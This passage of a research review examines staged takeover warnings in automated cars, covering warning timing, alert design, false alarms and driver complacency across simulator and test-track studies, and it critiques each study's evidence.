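Rodriguez Paras and Ferris (2023), in *Countermeasures to Detect and Combat Inattention While Driving Partially Automated Systems*, tested warnings given before the automation failed. The 24 drivers, aged 18 to 78, used partial automation in a desktop simulator, so they were supposed to watch the road. They also had to solve a puzzle on a tablet and count chickens beside the road.

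The steering, the speed control or both failed six times. Drivers received a cue 2 to 3 seconds before four of the failures. The cue was a red light for some drivers and a beeping alarm or vibrations on their arms and legs for others. Some cues also showed which system was about to fail.

Drivers reacted in under 5 seconds to failures that came with a cue, compared with roughly 15 to 20 seconds without one. The researchers timed reactions from the failure, so the cue gave drivers a head start of 2 or 3 seconds, but this is too short to explain the whole difference.

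Differences between the failures might explain part of this result. All drivers experienced the failures in the same order. The two without a cue involved boxes on the road and a curve, while three of the four with a cue had no obstacle. Drivers may also take a while to notice a failure that affects only the speed control. To isolate the effect of the cue, the study would have had to present the same failure with a cue to some drivers and without one to others.

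Heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly between lights, sounds and vibrations, or between simple and more informative cues. This is very weak evidence that the choice of cue doesn't affect workload, because sensor problems left usable data from only 18 drivers, about three for each of the six combinations of cue.

This comparison also doesn't show whether a cue lowers workload. That would have required comparing bodily signals after similar failures with and without cues. The cue wasn't a staged warning either, since no second alert followed it.

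An experiment from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found no advantage in giving warnings in two stages. In *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, Wang, Parker and colleagues (2023) divided 54 drivers, mostly around 20 years old, into two equal groups. One group saw the text "Takeover control" and heard a beep about 5 seconds later. The other saw and heard a specific instruction at the same time, such as to press the brake pedal to switch off the cruise control.

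Drivers given the staged alert responded slightly more slowly at every level of automation, but the difference was not significant. After driving with cruise control only, they also braked harder and varied their speed more. In conditional automation, when drivers were watching a video on a tablet, those with the staged alert looked away from the road more often. Ratings of trust and usability were about the same in both groups.

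This result is weak evidence against staged warnings. The first stage was silent, so a driver watching a video could easily have missed it and heard only the later beep. The other group also received more helpful instructions. Wang and colleagues say future work needs to separate these features. They also didn't measure workload or stress. Their experiment does show that splitting an alert into stages isn't enough on its own to make a takeover smoother.

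### Stages or extra notice?

In the comparisons that favour staged warnings, drivers often also learned earlier that they might have to act:

| Experiment | Alerts with an early warning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 12 s and 5 s before the collision | 5 s before the collision |
| van der Heiden and colleagues | From 20 s before the handover, with a voice at 1 s | Voice 1 s before the handover |
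| Rodriguez Paras and Ferris | 2 to 3 s before the failure (one cue) | No alert |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 to 16 s and 7 s before the hazard | No single-stage condition |

None of these experiments compared a staged warning with a single request given equally early. The abstracts of the 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues and the 2026 freeway experiment don't state when the alerts came, so they can't be used to separate the effect of staging from the effect of an earlier warning either.

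Extra notice probably helps by itself. In the 2020 experiment by Du, Yang and Zhou, drivers had a smaller skin response with 7 seconds to respond than with 4, although they received only one alert each time. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which single takeover requests 10 to 60 seconds ahead led to safer takeovers. In the zebra crossing experiment, the biggest improvement was in how rushed drivers felt, which extra time should directly affect.

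More notice doesn't always seem to help. Zhang and colleagues kept the final request at 7 seconds and varied the gap between the first warning and that request. Drivers took over faster when the gap was 5 or 7 seconds than when it was 3 or 9, even though the 9-second gap gave them the most notice. The researchers didn't measure workload or stress, so more notice might still steadily reduce both.

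To separate the two explanations, researchers could add one condition to the zebra crossing experiment:

| Condition | First alert | Second alert |
|---|---|---|
| Late request | Takeover request at 5 s | None |
| Early request | Takeover request at 12 s | None |
| Staged warning | Monitoring request at 12 s | Takeover request at 5 s |

The existing experiment compared only a late request with a staged warning, and found workload scores of 26.5 and 20.6 respectively. Adding an early request would separate the effect of extra notice (late versus early request) from the effect of the stages (early request versus staged warning).

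Suppose drivers with the early request gave an average rating of 21.6. Extra notice would then account for about 5 of the 6 points, and stages for only 1. If their average were 25.5, stages would account for most of the benefit.

Such an experiment would need more drivers than most experiments so far have had. If stages accounted for half of the improvement, or about 3 points, researchers would need about 100 drivers, each trying both the early request and the staged warning, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. This estimate assumes that scores vary as much from one drive to the next as they did in the 2019 experiment. If stages accounted for just 1 point, researchers would need about 900 drivers.

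Even in an experiment like this, the two early alerts would differ in more than the stages. A driver who gets a takeover request at 12 seconds has to start driving, while one who gets a monitoring request can just watch. Researchers could reduce this difference by using a pre-alert that always leads to a takeover and by letting drivers with the early request choose when to take control.

The distinction doesn't always matter to a manufacturer. A car often can't give a takeover request 12 seconds before it reaches a pedestrian, because its sensors haven't detected anyone yet. But it can use a map to identify an upcoming zebra crossing and ask the driver to watch the road. If it had requested a takeover that early in the 2019 experiment, drivers would have had to take over at all five crossings, although only two had pedestrians. Here the monitoring request makes the extra notice practical,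 so drivers benefit whichever explanation is right.

A planned motorway exit is different because the takeover can be planned well in advance, so a manufacturer could use either a staged warning or a single early request. The fair test of a staged warning at an exit is therefore whether drivers find it less demanding than a single request with the same notice.

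## How should staged warnings be timed and presented?

When a hazard blocks a motorway lane, a gap of 5 to 7 seconds between the first warning and the takeover request has worked best in simulators. At a planned handover, such as a motorway exit, drivers may need 20 seconds or more to settle into watching the road. These figures are based mostly on how fast drivers reacted, how well they felt they understood the scene and where they looked. Researchers have rarely compared how different gaps affect workload or stress.

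### The gap before the takeover request

In the 2021 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers playing Tetris heard a voice say "attention please" 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds before it said "take over please". The second message always came 7 seconds before the hazard. Each of the 32 drivers tried all four gaps. Both messages lasted 1.1 seconds and played at 70 decibels, a little louder than ordinary speech.

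| Average | 3 s gap | 5 s gap | 7 s gap | 9 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time, from "take over please" | 1.52 s | 1.15 s | 1.25 s | 1.52 s |
| First hand on the wheel, from "attention please" | 3.30 s | 3.64 s | 4.37 s | 5.39 s |
| Situation awareness score | 23.7 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| Largest combined acceleration | 1.53 m/s² | 1.62 m/s² | 1.48 m/s² | 1.61 m/s² |
| Rating of the gap (8 is just right, higher is too short) | 9.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
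| Usefulness (out of 15) | 10.5 | 11.8 | 11.7 | 10.3 |

The time at which drivers put a hand on the wheel helps explain why a 3-second gap was too short. On average, they did so 0.3 seconds after the takeover request began with the 3-second gap, but 1.4 seconds before it with a 5-second gap. With the longer gap, they therefore only had to steer or brake when the request came.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeovers were slow with the 9-second gap because the drivers' attention had drifted. Hand movements can't explain the delay, because drivers had a hand on the wheel 3.6 seconds before the request. The drivers also had a reason to go back to Tetris, which counted for 40 percent of a score that could win them up to 100 yuan. Liang and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by another team, which favoured a 7-second gap and found that a 9-second gap led drivers to pay more attention to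 their non-driving task.

Alternatively, drivers with 9 seconds to look around may have seen that there was no hurry. The hazards were stationary, one lane was always free and there was no other traffic. If so, their slower response was sensible and not a sign of distraction.

The 0.37-second difference in takeover time is also small, because a car at 100 km/h travels only about 10 metres in that time and the hazard was 194 metres away. Every driver avoided the hazard. Peak acceleration was so low with all four gaps that a better gap could have done little to make the takeover smoother.

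The situation awareness results are stronger evidence against a 3-second gap than for any particular longer gap. Scores were significantly lower with a 3-second gap than with a 5-second gap, but the differences between 3 seconds and both 7 and 9 seconds fell just short of significance. The researchers didn't correct for making six comparisons. Drivers rated their awareness after the whole takeover, so the scores include what they noticed after the second message.

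Zhang and colleagues concluded that 5 seconds was the best gap, but their experiment is too narrow to support a general rule. The drivers were 19 to 26 years old and had driven only about 206 km each in the past year. Drivers would probably need longer if they had to keep track of other cars. In *How to Determine the Time-Intervals of Two-Stage Warning Systems*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested the same gaps on an empty road and with 20 vehicles per kilometre. Gaps of 5 and 7 seconds worked best overall, but their benefits varied with the traffic.

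A longer gap also requires the car to detect a hazard from further away. With a 5-second gap, the first warning comes 12 seconds before the hazard, or 333 metres at 100 km/h. With a 9-second gap, the distance is 444 metres.

### Drivers who worry more

A short gap may be hardest on anxious drivers. Zhang and colleagues used a 19-item questionnaire to measure neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions and find problems hard to deal with, and split the drivers at the median score. Those above it reported less situation awareness than the others with the 3-second gap, but the two groups did not differ significantly with longer gaps.

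The researchers suggest that worrying about an accident takes anxious drivers' attention off the road. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure stress or worry during the takeover. The awareness score also falls when a situation feels demanding, so anxious drivers might have scored lower just because they felt more pressed. The difference in how the gap affected the two groups also fell just short of statistical significance.

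The paper is inconsistent about whether drivers high in neuroticism took over more slowly. One sentence in the results says they were slower with the 3- and 9-second gaps, but the paper's table shows they were faster on average across all gaps (1.25 seconds against 1.47), and the discussion also describes them as fast. The sentence in the results probably swaps the groups by mistake. The overall difference wasn't significant, so it would be unwise to base a design on either version.

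Zhang and colleagues recommend longer gaps for drivers high in neuroticism. Their results support avoiding the 3-second gap, but these drivers reported more awareness at 5 seconds than at 7. A manufacturer is unlikely to know a driver's personality, so it could more easily avoid very short gaps for everyone.

### Planned handovers

When a car's automation is set to end at the next exit, the car can warn the driver a minute ahead. In *Two-stage transition procedure reduces potential hazards on planned transitions in automated driving*, Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024) used a simulator to test three versions of this warning. One only notified drivers that a takeover request was coming. Another asked them to stop their non-driving task and watch the traffic with both hands free for about a minute. The third made the same request and added road signs.

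Drivers given the preparation request took over faster than drivers given a single-stage request, and failed less often at changing lanes afterwards. Road signs helped further. Only notifying drivers that a request was coming was ineffective. This suggests that the first stage should tell drivers what to do, because drivers who only know that a request is coming can keep watching a film until it arrives.

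Hasegawa and colleagues also recorded where drivers looked during the preparation. The drivers' gaze was busy and spread widely at first, then became steadier and more central after about 20 to 30 seconds. The researchers interpret this change as a sign of growing situation awareness, though a steady gaze doesn't prove that a driver has understood the traffic. The timing is consistent with the video experiment described earlier, in which people judged speeds better after 20-second clips than after 12-second ones.

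This is compatible with the 5-second gap because Zhang and colleagues looked for the gap that produced a quick response to a simple hazard on an empty road, while Hasegawa and colleagues recorded how long drivers' eyes took to settle without time pressure. Recommended time budgets also vary with what was measured. Gruden and colleagues cite one experiment in which drivers reacted best overall with 6 seconds and another in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

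Drivers given long notice may misjudge how urgent the situation is. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023), a conference paper from Penn State University, describes how 32 people used up to 60 seconds' notice before a freeway exit. Each completed 12 takeovers in a simulator. The researchers identified eight strategies for dividing attention and choosing when to take over.

When takeover requests came in several stages, drivers were less likely to switch back and forth between the road and their non-driving task, spent less time preparing, and took over earlier. Less switching is probably useful, since a driver who returns to a game has to check the traffic again afterwards. Taking over earlier is a less obvious benefit, because a driver with 40 seconds left before an exit loses nothing by waiting if they keep watching the road.

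A car can also continuously show the time left before the driver must take over. In *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars* (2018), Holländer and Pfleging compared a countdown in seconds, a shrinking bar and no indicator. Twenty-four people aged 21 to 64 sat in a fixed-base simulator and wrote messages, corrected an email or watched a video, on a phone or on a screen in the centre of the car. The indicator appeared on the same screen as the task. After about 90 seconds, the car beeped and displayed a takeover request on the windscreen.

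Neither the bar nor the countdown significantly changed reaction time or workload, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire designed for drivers. But drivers found the bar easier to use, and 18 of the 24 preferred it. Four of them said they could follow it out of the corner of their eye, which helped them prepare mentally. Five people preferred the countdown, but two called it "pressurizing" and four said they had ignored it.

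These comments suggest that a countdown may add time pressure, although the workload scores didn't show it. Twenty-four people are too few to reliably detect even a medium difference. The task also put little pressure on drivers, because anyone who failed to respond within 10 seconds would only have missed the exit.

Holländer and Pfleging conclude that giving drivers an indicator improves their driving after the takeover, but their statistical test showed no significant difference in driving quality. They recommend a bar combined with a number, which seven of the 24 participants had suggested but none had tried.

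### Sound and speech

A designer can make the first warning mild and keep the urgent sound for the takeover request. Research by NHTSA on forward collision warnings identified five features that mainly determine how urgent a sound seems:

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Frequency | How high the sound is |
| Harmonics | Extra tones above the main one |
| Pulse duration | How long each pulse lasts |
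| Peak-to-total-time ratio | How much of a pulse is at full volume |
| Interburst interval | How long the silence between bursts lasts |

The peak-to-total-time ratio is closely related to sudden onset, because a pulse that fades in and out spends less time at full volume. Loudness may still have an effect, although it isn't on the list. The research was about warnings meant to prompt immediate braking, so its results may not fully apply to messages meant only to get drivers to look up.

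An urgent sound isn't necessarily stressful, and experiments by Kraut and colleagues and by Hu and Hu had conflicting results. Both varied the takeover request itself, so they provide little evidence on whether a gentle first warning makes a harsh second one easier to take.

Speech makes the stages easy to tell apart because drivers already understand a phrase like "Attention please", whereas they have to learn that one tone means "look up" and another means "take over". But speech takes time. With the 5-second gap, drivers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues took over after 1.15 seconds on average, just as the 1.1-second message ended. Some may have started to move as soon as they heard the voice. Holländer and Pfleging cite earlier work suggesting that spoken warnings may perform worse than abstract sounds.

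*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a 2025 paper about drivers who had been allowed to sleep, describes a takeover request that escalated over 30 seconds. The car raised the driver's backrest, showed a red steering wheel symbol and sounded a tone, while a voice said that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. The tone then repeated every 5 seconds and became continuous for the last 5. If the driver still hadn't responded, an alarm sounded and the car stopped.

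In this design, the harshest sound comes last, so drivers who respond to the voice never hear it. This could be a sensible way to limit any stress that harsh sounds cause, but the whole sequence needs far more time than a blocked lane usually allows.

### Giving a reason

A warning can also explain why the car needs the driver or what the driver should do. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) cites an experiment in which the car gave an explanation 30 seconds before a critical situation and the takeover request 15 seconds before it. People generally preferred this to no early alert and to hearing the explanation together with the request. The paper concludes that people need time to process an explanation before they take control. The explanation therefore fits naturally in the first stage of a staged warning.

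Telling drivers which action to take makes them respond only slightly faster. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) showed 45 people videos filmed from a moving car. A cue told them either which action they would have to take, a lane change or a speed change, or only that one of the two was coming. They pressed a button to respond, on average after 585 milliseconds with the specific cue and 628 with the general one. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers a little over a metre in the 43 milliseconds saved.

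In half the trials, participants had to decide after the cue whether a string of letters was a real word. This task stood in for a distraction such as an incoming phone call. With this distraction, the benefit of the specific cue shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds. The specific cue also made people about 31 milliseconds slower to judge the letters, perhaps because they were already preparing to change lanes or speed.

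These differences are tiny, and pressing a button is much easier than steering through traffic. Berger and colleagues measured only speed and errors, so their results don't show whether a specific cue makes a takeover feel less demanding. A longer message might add to the load. *Investigating the impact of in-vehicle warning information complexity on drivers* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that responses to warnings depended on drivers' working memory and cognitive load, and that detailed warnings using both sight and sound can help drivers understand the situation. A detailed message may therefore work better for a driver who has time to listen than for one who is already overloaded.

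### Where to show the warning

A head-up display projects information into the driver's view of the road, while a conventional display requires the driver to look down or to the side. Gomaa and colleagues cite earlier research in which head-up displays led to faster reactions and lower workload. But a driver looking at a phone may not see the windscreen. In Holländer and Pfleging's experiment, 10 of the 24 participants suggested showing the takeover request on whichever device the driver was using.

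Drivers can notice sound and vibration wherever they are looking. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which both produced faster responses than visual warnings. A display can still add detail once the sound has caught the driver's attention. The direction of a signal seems to matter less. In *Takeover requests for automated driving* (2022), Huang and Pitts found that the side a signal came from had only a marginally significant effect on takeover time.

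Few of these choices have good evidence on workload or stress:

| Choice | Workload or stress | Speed and other results |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between warnings (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) | Not measured | Fastest with 5 or 7 s |
| Preparation request (Hasegawa and colleagues) | Not reported | Faster, with fewer failed lane changes |
| Bar or countdown (Holländer and Pfleging) | No significant difference in workload | No significant difference in speed; most preferred the bar |
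| Assertive sound (Kraut and colleagues) | No difference in stress | Faster, with harder braking |
| Beep rate (Hu and Hu) | Affected bodily signs of stress | Unclear |
| Head-up display (earlier research) | Lower workload | Faster |
| Naming the action (Berger and colleagues) | Not measured | About 0.04 s faster |

### Adapting the warning to the driver

Since the best timing depends on the traffic and the driver, some researchers want the car to choose it each time. In their 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to the time the car predicts a driver will need:

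$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

The buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to take over in 2 seconds would therefore get 8.35 seconds in total, and one predicted to take 5 seconds would get 10.30. Oddly, the total drops just past the 3-second threshold, from 9.35 seconds for a driver predicted to take 3 seconds to 8.40 for one predicted to take 3.1.

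The buffers are based on how much more or less time the 57 drivers said they would have liked. Most wanted more than the 7 seconds they had. The adaptive rule's average error in matching their preferences was 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But a fixed 8 or 9 seconds would probably also have matched their preferences better, so the improvement may come from giving everyone more time rather than from adapting to each driver.

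Liang and colleagues also found that drivers did best, and felt safest, when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. Because the budget was always 7 seconds, these drivers had taken over within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have been more skilful or faced easier traffic, so the result doesn't show that slower drivers would take over equally well if given the same buffer. The researchers acknowledge that none of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget.

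A car also has to recognise when there isn't enough time for stages. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions*, a 2026 paper, describes a rule for this. The car adds up the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car. It compares the total with the time left before it gets too close to the hazard:

$$\text{time left} = \frac{\text{distance to the hazard} - \text{minimum safe distance}}{\text{speed}}$$

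If the time left before the car reaches the minimum safe distance from the hazard is shorter than the time the driver needs to take over and steady the car, the car makes the warning more urgent and starts to brake or steer by itself. Suppose a driver needs 3 seconds to take over and another 8 to steady the car, for a total of 11, and the minimum safe distance is 30 metres. At 100 km/h, a first warning 16 seconds before the hazard leaves 14.9 seconds, which is enough. A warning 10 seconds before the hazard leaves only 8.9, so the car should help with the manoeuvre. The rule is based only on time, so a driver could still find the takeover stressful even when there is enough time.

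Adapting a warning to a driver's workload is harder because the car has to measure that workload first. Jungbluth, Rekrut and colleagues, in *Tailoring Takeover Requests in Autonomous Driving to Mental Workload*, recorded the brain activity of 40 drivers who had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over. They estimated workload from the ratio of two brain rhythms. Estimated workload was higher after the takeover than before in 68 percent of cases with 4 seconds, 66 percent with 8 and 61 percent with 12. These differences weren't significant.

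The workload estimates were unstable, probably because the researchers used dry electrodes, which are more convenient in a car than gel electrodes. In about a third of cases, workload appeared to fall when drivers took over. A car that used these estimates to adjust its warnings would often adjust them in the wrong direction.

Gomaa and colleagues propose adapting the display as well as the timing. In a simulator experiment with 29 drivers, they compared a head-up display with a tablet mounted 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. They recommend the head-up display for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings and the tablet for hazardous events in simple surroundings. These recommendations come from comparing fixed displays, so it is unclear whether drivers would benefit from a car that switched between them. A warning that appears in a different place each time might take longer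 to find.

Other recent systems react too late to time a first warning. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates takeover risk from workload, driving style and other information, and they present it as a basis for adapting when a car prompts its driver. It anticipated risky encounters with other vehicles by up to 0.78 seconds. That might be enough time to prepare the brakes, but it is too short to allow a 5-second gap between warnings.

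*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates, from a driver's steering and pedal use, how accurately they judge distances, how strongly they react to approaching objects and how delayed their actions are. In a test with 41 drivers, the model predicted more of the dangerous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that didn't update these estimates. But it works only once the driver is steering, so it could help determine when a car should correct a poor takeover but wouldn't change the alert.

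### Scent as an early warning

A smell might prepare a driver without startling them. In the peppermint experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, drivers watched the road in a simulator for about 20 minutes before a beep signaled them to take over.

| | Beep only | Scent released at the beep | Scent released 3 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 3.78 s (9 takeovers) | 3.18 s (11) | 2.12 s (6) |
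| Collisions | 6 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 3 of 8 |
| Average comfort (out of 7) | 3.33 | 4.27 | 4.43 |

The early scent seems to have worked best, but one more collision would have raised its collision rate to 50%, the same as with the beep alone. Because some trials were lost and the scenarios differed, Wang and colleagues treat these patterns only as hypotheses. They asked about comfort and annoyance but didn't measure workload or stress during the takeover.

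Timing is a particular problem with scent. In a pilot test, eight people noticed the smell about 3 seconds after the experimenter sprayed it. A scent released 3 seconds before the beep would therefore have reached drivers at about the same time as the beep, and one released with the beep would have reached them when many had already taken over. To give drivers a first warning 5 seconds before the takeover request, the car would have to release the scent about 8 seconds before the request.

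## When do staged warnings fail or cause new problems?

Staged warnings fail when a car detects a hazard too late to give two alerts. Even when there is time, drivers may learn to ignore early warnings that often turn out to be unnecessary, or wait for a final request that never comes. Most of the evidence on these side effects comes from drivers who were steering by hand or supervising partial automation, so it applies only loosely to drivers playing a game in a Level 3 car.

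### Hazards that appear too late

With a 5-second gap and a 7-second time budget, the first warning has to come 12 seconds before the hazard. The table gives the distance a car covers in that time, and the time it would have if it detected a hazard 150 metres ahead:

| Speed | Distance covered in 12 s | Time left after detection at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 167 m | 10.8 s |
| 100 km/h | 333 m | 5.4 s |
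| 130 km/h | 433 m | 4.2 s |

The 150 metres is only an example, but at 100 km/h it wouldn't leave enough time for even a single 7-second request. If the car used the first 2 seconds for "attention please", the driver would have just 3.4 seconds after "take over please". It would be better for the car to request a takeover at once or start braking by itself.

Longer-range sensors don't help when something blocks their view. In a test-track experiment (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*), the car ahead swerved to reveal a stationary object about 60 metres away. This left the driver about 3 seconds at 70 km/h, and would have left 2.2 seconds at 100 km/h.

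A map can give much earlier notice of things that stay in one place, such as exits, zebra crossings and long-term roadworks. It can't warn of a crash that happened a minute ago, but another vehicle might. Some cars can send messages directly to other cars up to 800 metres away, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* (2024). A car covers 800 metres in 29 seconds at 100 km/h and 22 seconds at 130 km/h.

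The 2024 experiment tested such messages on 32 people aged 24 to 46, who steered by hand in a moving simulator. A tree hid a broken-down car behind a bend on a country road, so drivers couldn't see it until they were 44 metres away. At 100 km/h, they would reach it in 1.6 seconds, and even a driver who braked instantly at 8 m/s² would need 48 metres to stop.

Half the drivers received a warning 250 metres before the broken-down car, which gave them 9 seconds at their speed. The researchers had wondered whether looking for a danger they couldn't see would slow drivers' reactions, but found no sign of this. However, drivers seldom noticed the extra information in the warning, and it confused some of those who did.

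Messages can also reveal moving hazards. In Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum's *Cooperative warning systems* (2016), 80 people drove by hand through a simulated town where parked cars or oncoming traffic hid a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vehicle. Without warnings, 78 percent of these encounters ended in a near miss, in which the driver came within a second of reaching the other road user. With reliable warnings, 6 to 12 percent did.

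Drivers in a Level 3 car may still need help after an early message. A US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) study supports using alerts from connected vehicles together with electronic roadside signs. But 65 percent of the drivers with Level 3 automation switched it off around the time of the lane change, and as a group they changed lanes less smoothly than drivers without it.

A message also depends on someone else having detected the hazard. In 2024, Volkswagen was the only manufacturer selling cars with this technology in Europe. If one car in ten could send messages, only one broken-down car in ten could warn drivers directly, although passing cars might report some of the others. Vehicles also can't report a hazard that hasn't appeared yet, such as a deer about to jump out of a forest.

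A car therefore still needs a sudden alert for hazards that nobody has reported. Monitoring requests can prepare drivers for some of these hazards, but many of the requests will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Early warnings that lead to nothing

Pedestrians appeared at two of the five crossings in the zebra crossing experiment by Lu and colleagues. On ordinary roads, the share is probably much lower. If it were one in 50, drivers would put down their game unnecessarily 49 times for each time a pedestrian appeared.

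Kass, in a dissertation from the University of Würzburg, cites studies of everyday driving in which about half of all forward collision alarms were counted as unnecessary because drivers responded little or not at all. These alarms come when a collision seems imminent. An earlier warning has to rely on weaker evidence of danger, so it will probably be wrong more often.

People may respond less to a warning after several false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes early experiments by Breznitz. He warned people for three minutes that an electric shock was coming, and they could press a pedal to pay for a weaker shock. Then he cancelled the shock. When he repeated this, fewer people pressed the pedal, and those who did pressed it later and fewer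 times.

The effect may depend on whether people can see what triggered the warning. Researchers call a warning false if it has no apparent cause, and unnecessary if it has an understandable one, such as a pedestrian who waited at the kerb and didn't cross.

Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum compared the two. Some drivers had a system that was always right. For others, 8 of the 20 warnings were either false or unnecessary. The warning was a picture projected into the driver's view, and half the drivers who received warnings also heard a quiet tone. The table gives the number of near misses in situations where the warning was correct:

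| Type of system | Picture and tone | Picture only |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 14 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Some false warnings | 23 of 119 | 11 of 120 |
| Some unnecessary warnings | 1 of 120 | 19 of 120 |

When warnings included a tone, drivers who had experienced false warnings braked later than average and had more near misses. Drivers who had experienced unnecessary warnings did not show these effects and braked slightly earlier. Without the tone, the warnings' reliability had no significant effect. Naujoks and colleagues therefore recommend making early warnings less urgent, which suits a staged design with a mild first alert.

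The counts support that advice less clearly than they might seem to. With the picture alone, near misses rose from 7 to 19 when some warnings were unnecessary, a larger rise than the one from 14 to 23 that the researchers attribute to false warnings with a tone. Each number in the table comes from only ten drivers, so a few careless or cautious people could account for much of the pattern. A driver looking at a phone would also miss a silent picture.

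The benefit of warnings was much larger than these differences. Even with the worst system, drivers had near misses in fewer than one in five situations, compared with nearly four in five without warnings. Naujoks and colleagues cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which concluded that warning systems need to be right about 70 percent of the time to be useful. The system in the Naujoks study was right 60 percent of the time and still prevented most near misses, probably because drivers could not otherwise see the danger.

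In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) tested something closer to a monitoring request. In a moving simulator, 34 volunteers rode in an automated car on a highway for 32 minutes. At 16 places where the car might lose track of its lane, drivers received a notification to be especially vigilant. The car then drifted every time for some drivers and rarely for others.

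Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift when the notices rarely came true and they couldn't see why the car was drifting. Some of them also responded later. Late responses were less common when every notice came true. However, each of the eight combinations of conditions had only about four drivers. Not taking over early may have been a sensible response to notices that were usually wrong, but the late responses are harder to justify.

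Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019) looked for a cry-wolf effect in videos from the zebra crossing experiment. Every driver looked up after every monitoring request, including those who had never seen a pedestrian at a crossing, but those drivers were less likely to ready their hands and feet. By the third crossing, none of the four drivers who had experienced two unnecessary requests moved a foot towards the brake, while all four who had taken over twice did. Three of six drivers with two unnecessary requests readied their hands, compared with three of three who had taken over twice.

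With groups this small, the researchers describe only trends. If the trends are real, drivers who get unnecessary monitoring requests still look at the road, at least at first, but are slower to brake. A real takeover seemed to make drivers more prepared again, as in Breznitz's experiments, but this would help little if real hazards were months apart.

In the 2024 simulator experiment, all 32 drivers received a false warning that the car in front was braking hard. They responded appropriately, and the researchers judged that such a warning could cause an accident but was unlikely to. Each driver received only one false warning, so the experiment did not test whether people learn to ignore them.

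Designers can therefore best address the cry-wolf problem by giving early warnings only where drivers can understand the reason, and by stating that reason in the warning. "Crossing ahead, please watch the road" would make sense to a driver even if the crossing were empty. No experiment has yet followed drivers through hundreds of such requests, so it is unclear how long they would keep responding.

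### Waiting for a request that doesn't come

Drivers who know that a second alert will follow may stop looking for hazards themselves. In the zebra crossing experiment, 3 of 38 drivers hit pedestrians when the takeover request they expected did not come. Drivers in van der Heiden's experiment watched the road less before an expected pre-alert. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* cites a simulator study of 40 people in which earlier warnings reduced situation awareness during ordinary driving because drivers relied on them.

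A driver can fail to act even if never promised an alert. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. The instructions said the car had limitations and drivers had to intervene when needed. The car reminded them to look at the road if they looked away too much. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a car-shaped balloon or a filled garbage bag. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

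Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. The reminders had kept these drivers' eyes on the road, but the drivers didn't realise in time that they had to act.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either. Pipkorn and colleagues analysed the same 76 drives in more detail. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel during the event, almost half never steered, and none braked.

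Trust made a much clearer difference. Of the 46 drivers who said they had highly trusted the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 with low trust. Drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't acted. All the drivers worked for Volvo, which built the car, and may have trusted it more than other people would. The balloon or garbage bag couldn't have hurt anyone, so some drivers may have been less worried about hitting it than they would have been about hitting an object on a real road.

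These drivers had partial automation and weren't supposed to wait for an alert, whereas Level 3 drivers may. Monitoring requests blur this distinction because the driver has to watch the road for a few seconds, as in a Level 2 car, while it still seems that the car will issue a takeover request if anything happens.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examines automation failures that come without a takeover request. Wang, Yan and colleagues had 48 people aged 23 to 42 supervise partial automation in a moving simulator, on city streets by day or by night. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to deal with, such as roadworks or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and the car never gave an alert.

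Most drivers had a display projected onto their view of the road. One version drew boxes around everything the car had detected, so an object without a box was one the car hadn't detected. Another drew the car's planned path, which could run straight through the hazard during a failure. A third version combined the two, and a comparison group had no display.

Drivers failed to steer or brake in 32 of the 218 events analysed. When they did respond, they had an average of only 1.1 seconds left before the collision. The simulator paused as soon as a driver steered or braked, so some of the takeovers counted as successful might still have ended in a crash. All the drivers had also practised with a failure beforehand, which probably made them more alert than people who have used a reliable car for months.

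When drivers responded, they had about 0.6 seconds less left before the collision at night than by day, and about a second less when something initially hid the hazard. The paper's discussion describes drivers as more aware at night, but the awareness ratings in its results table are lower at night.

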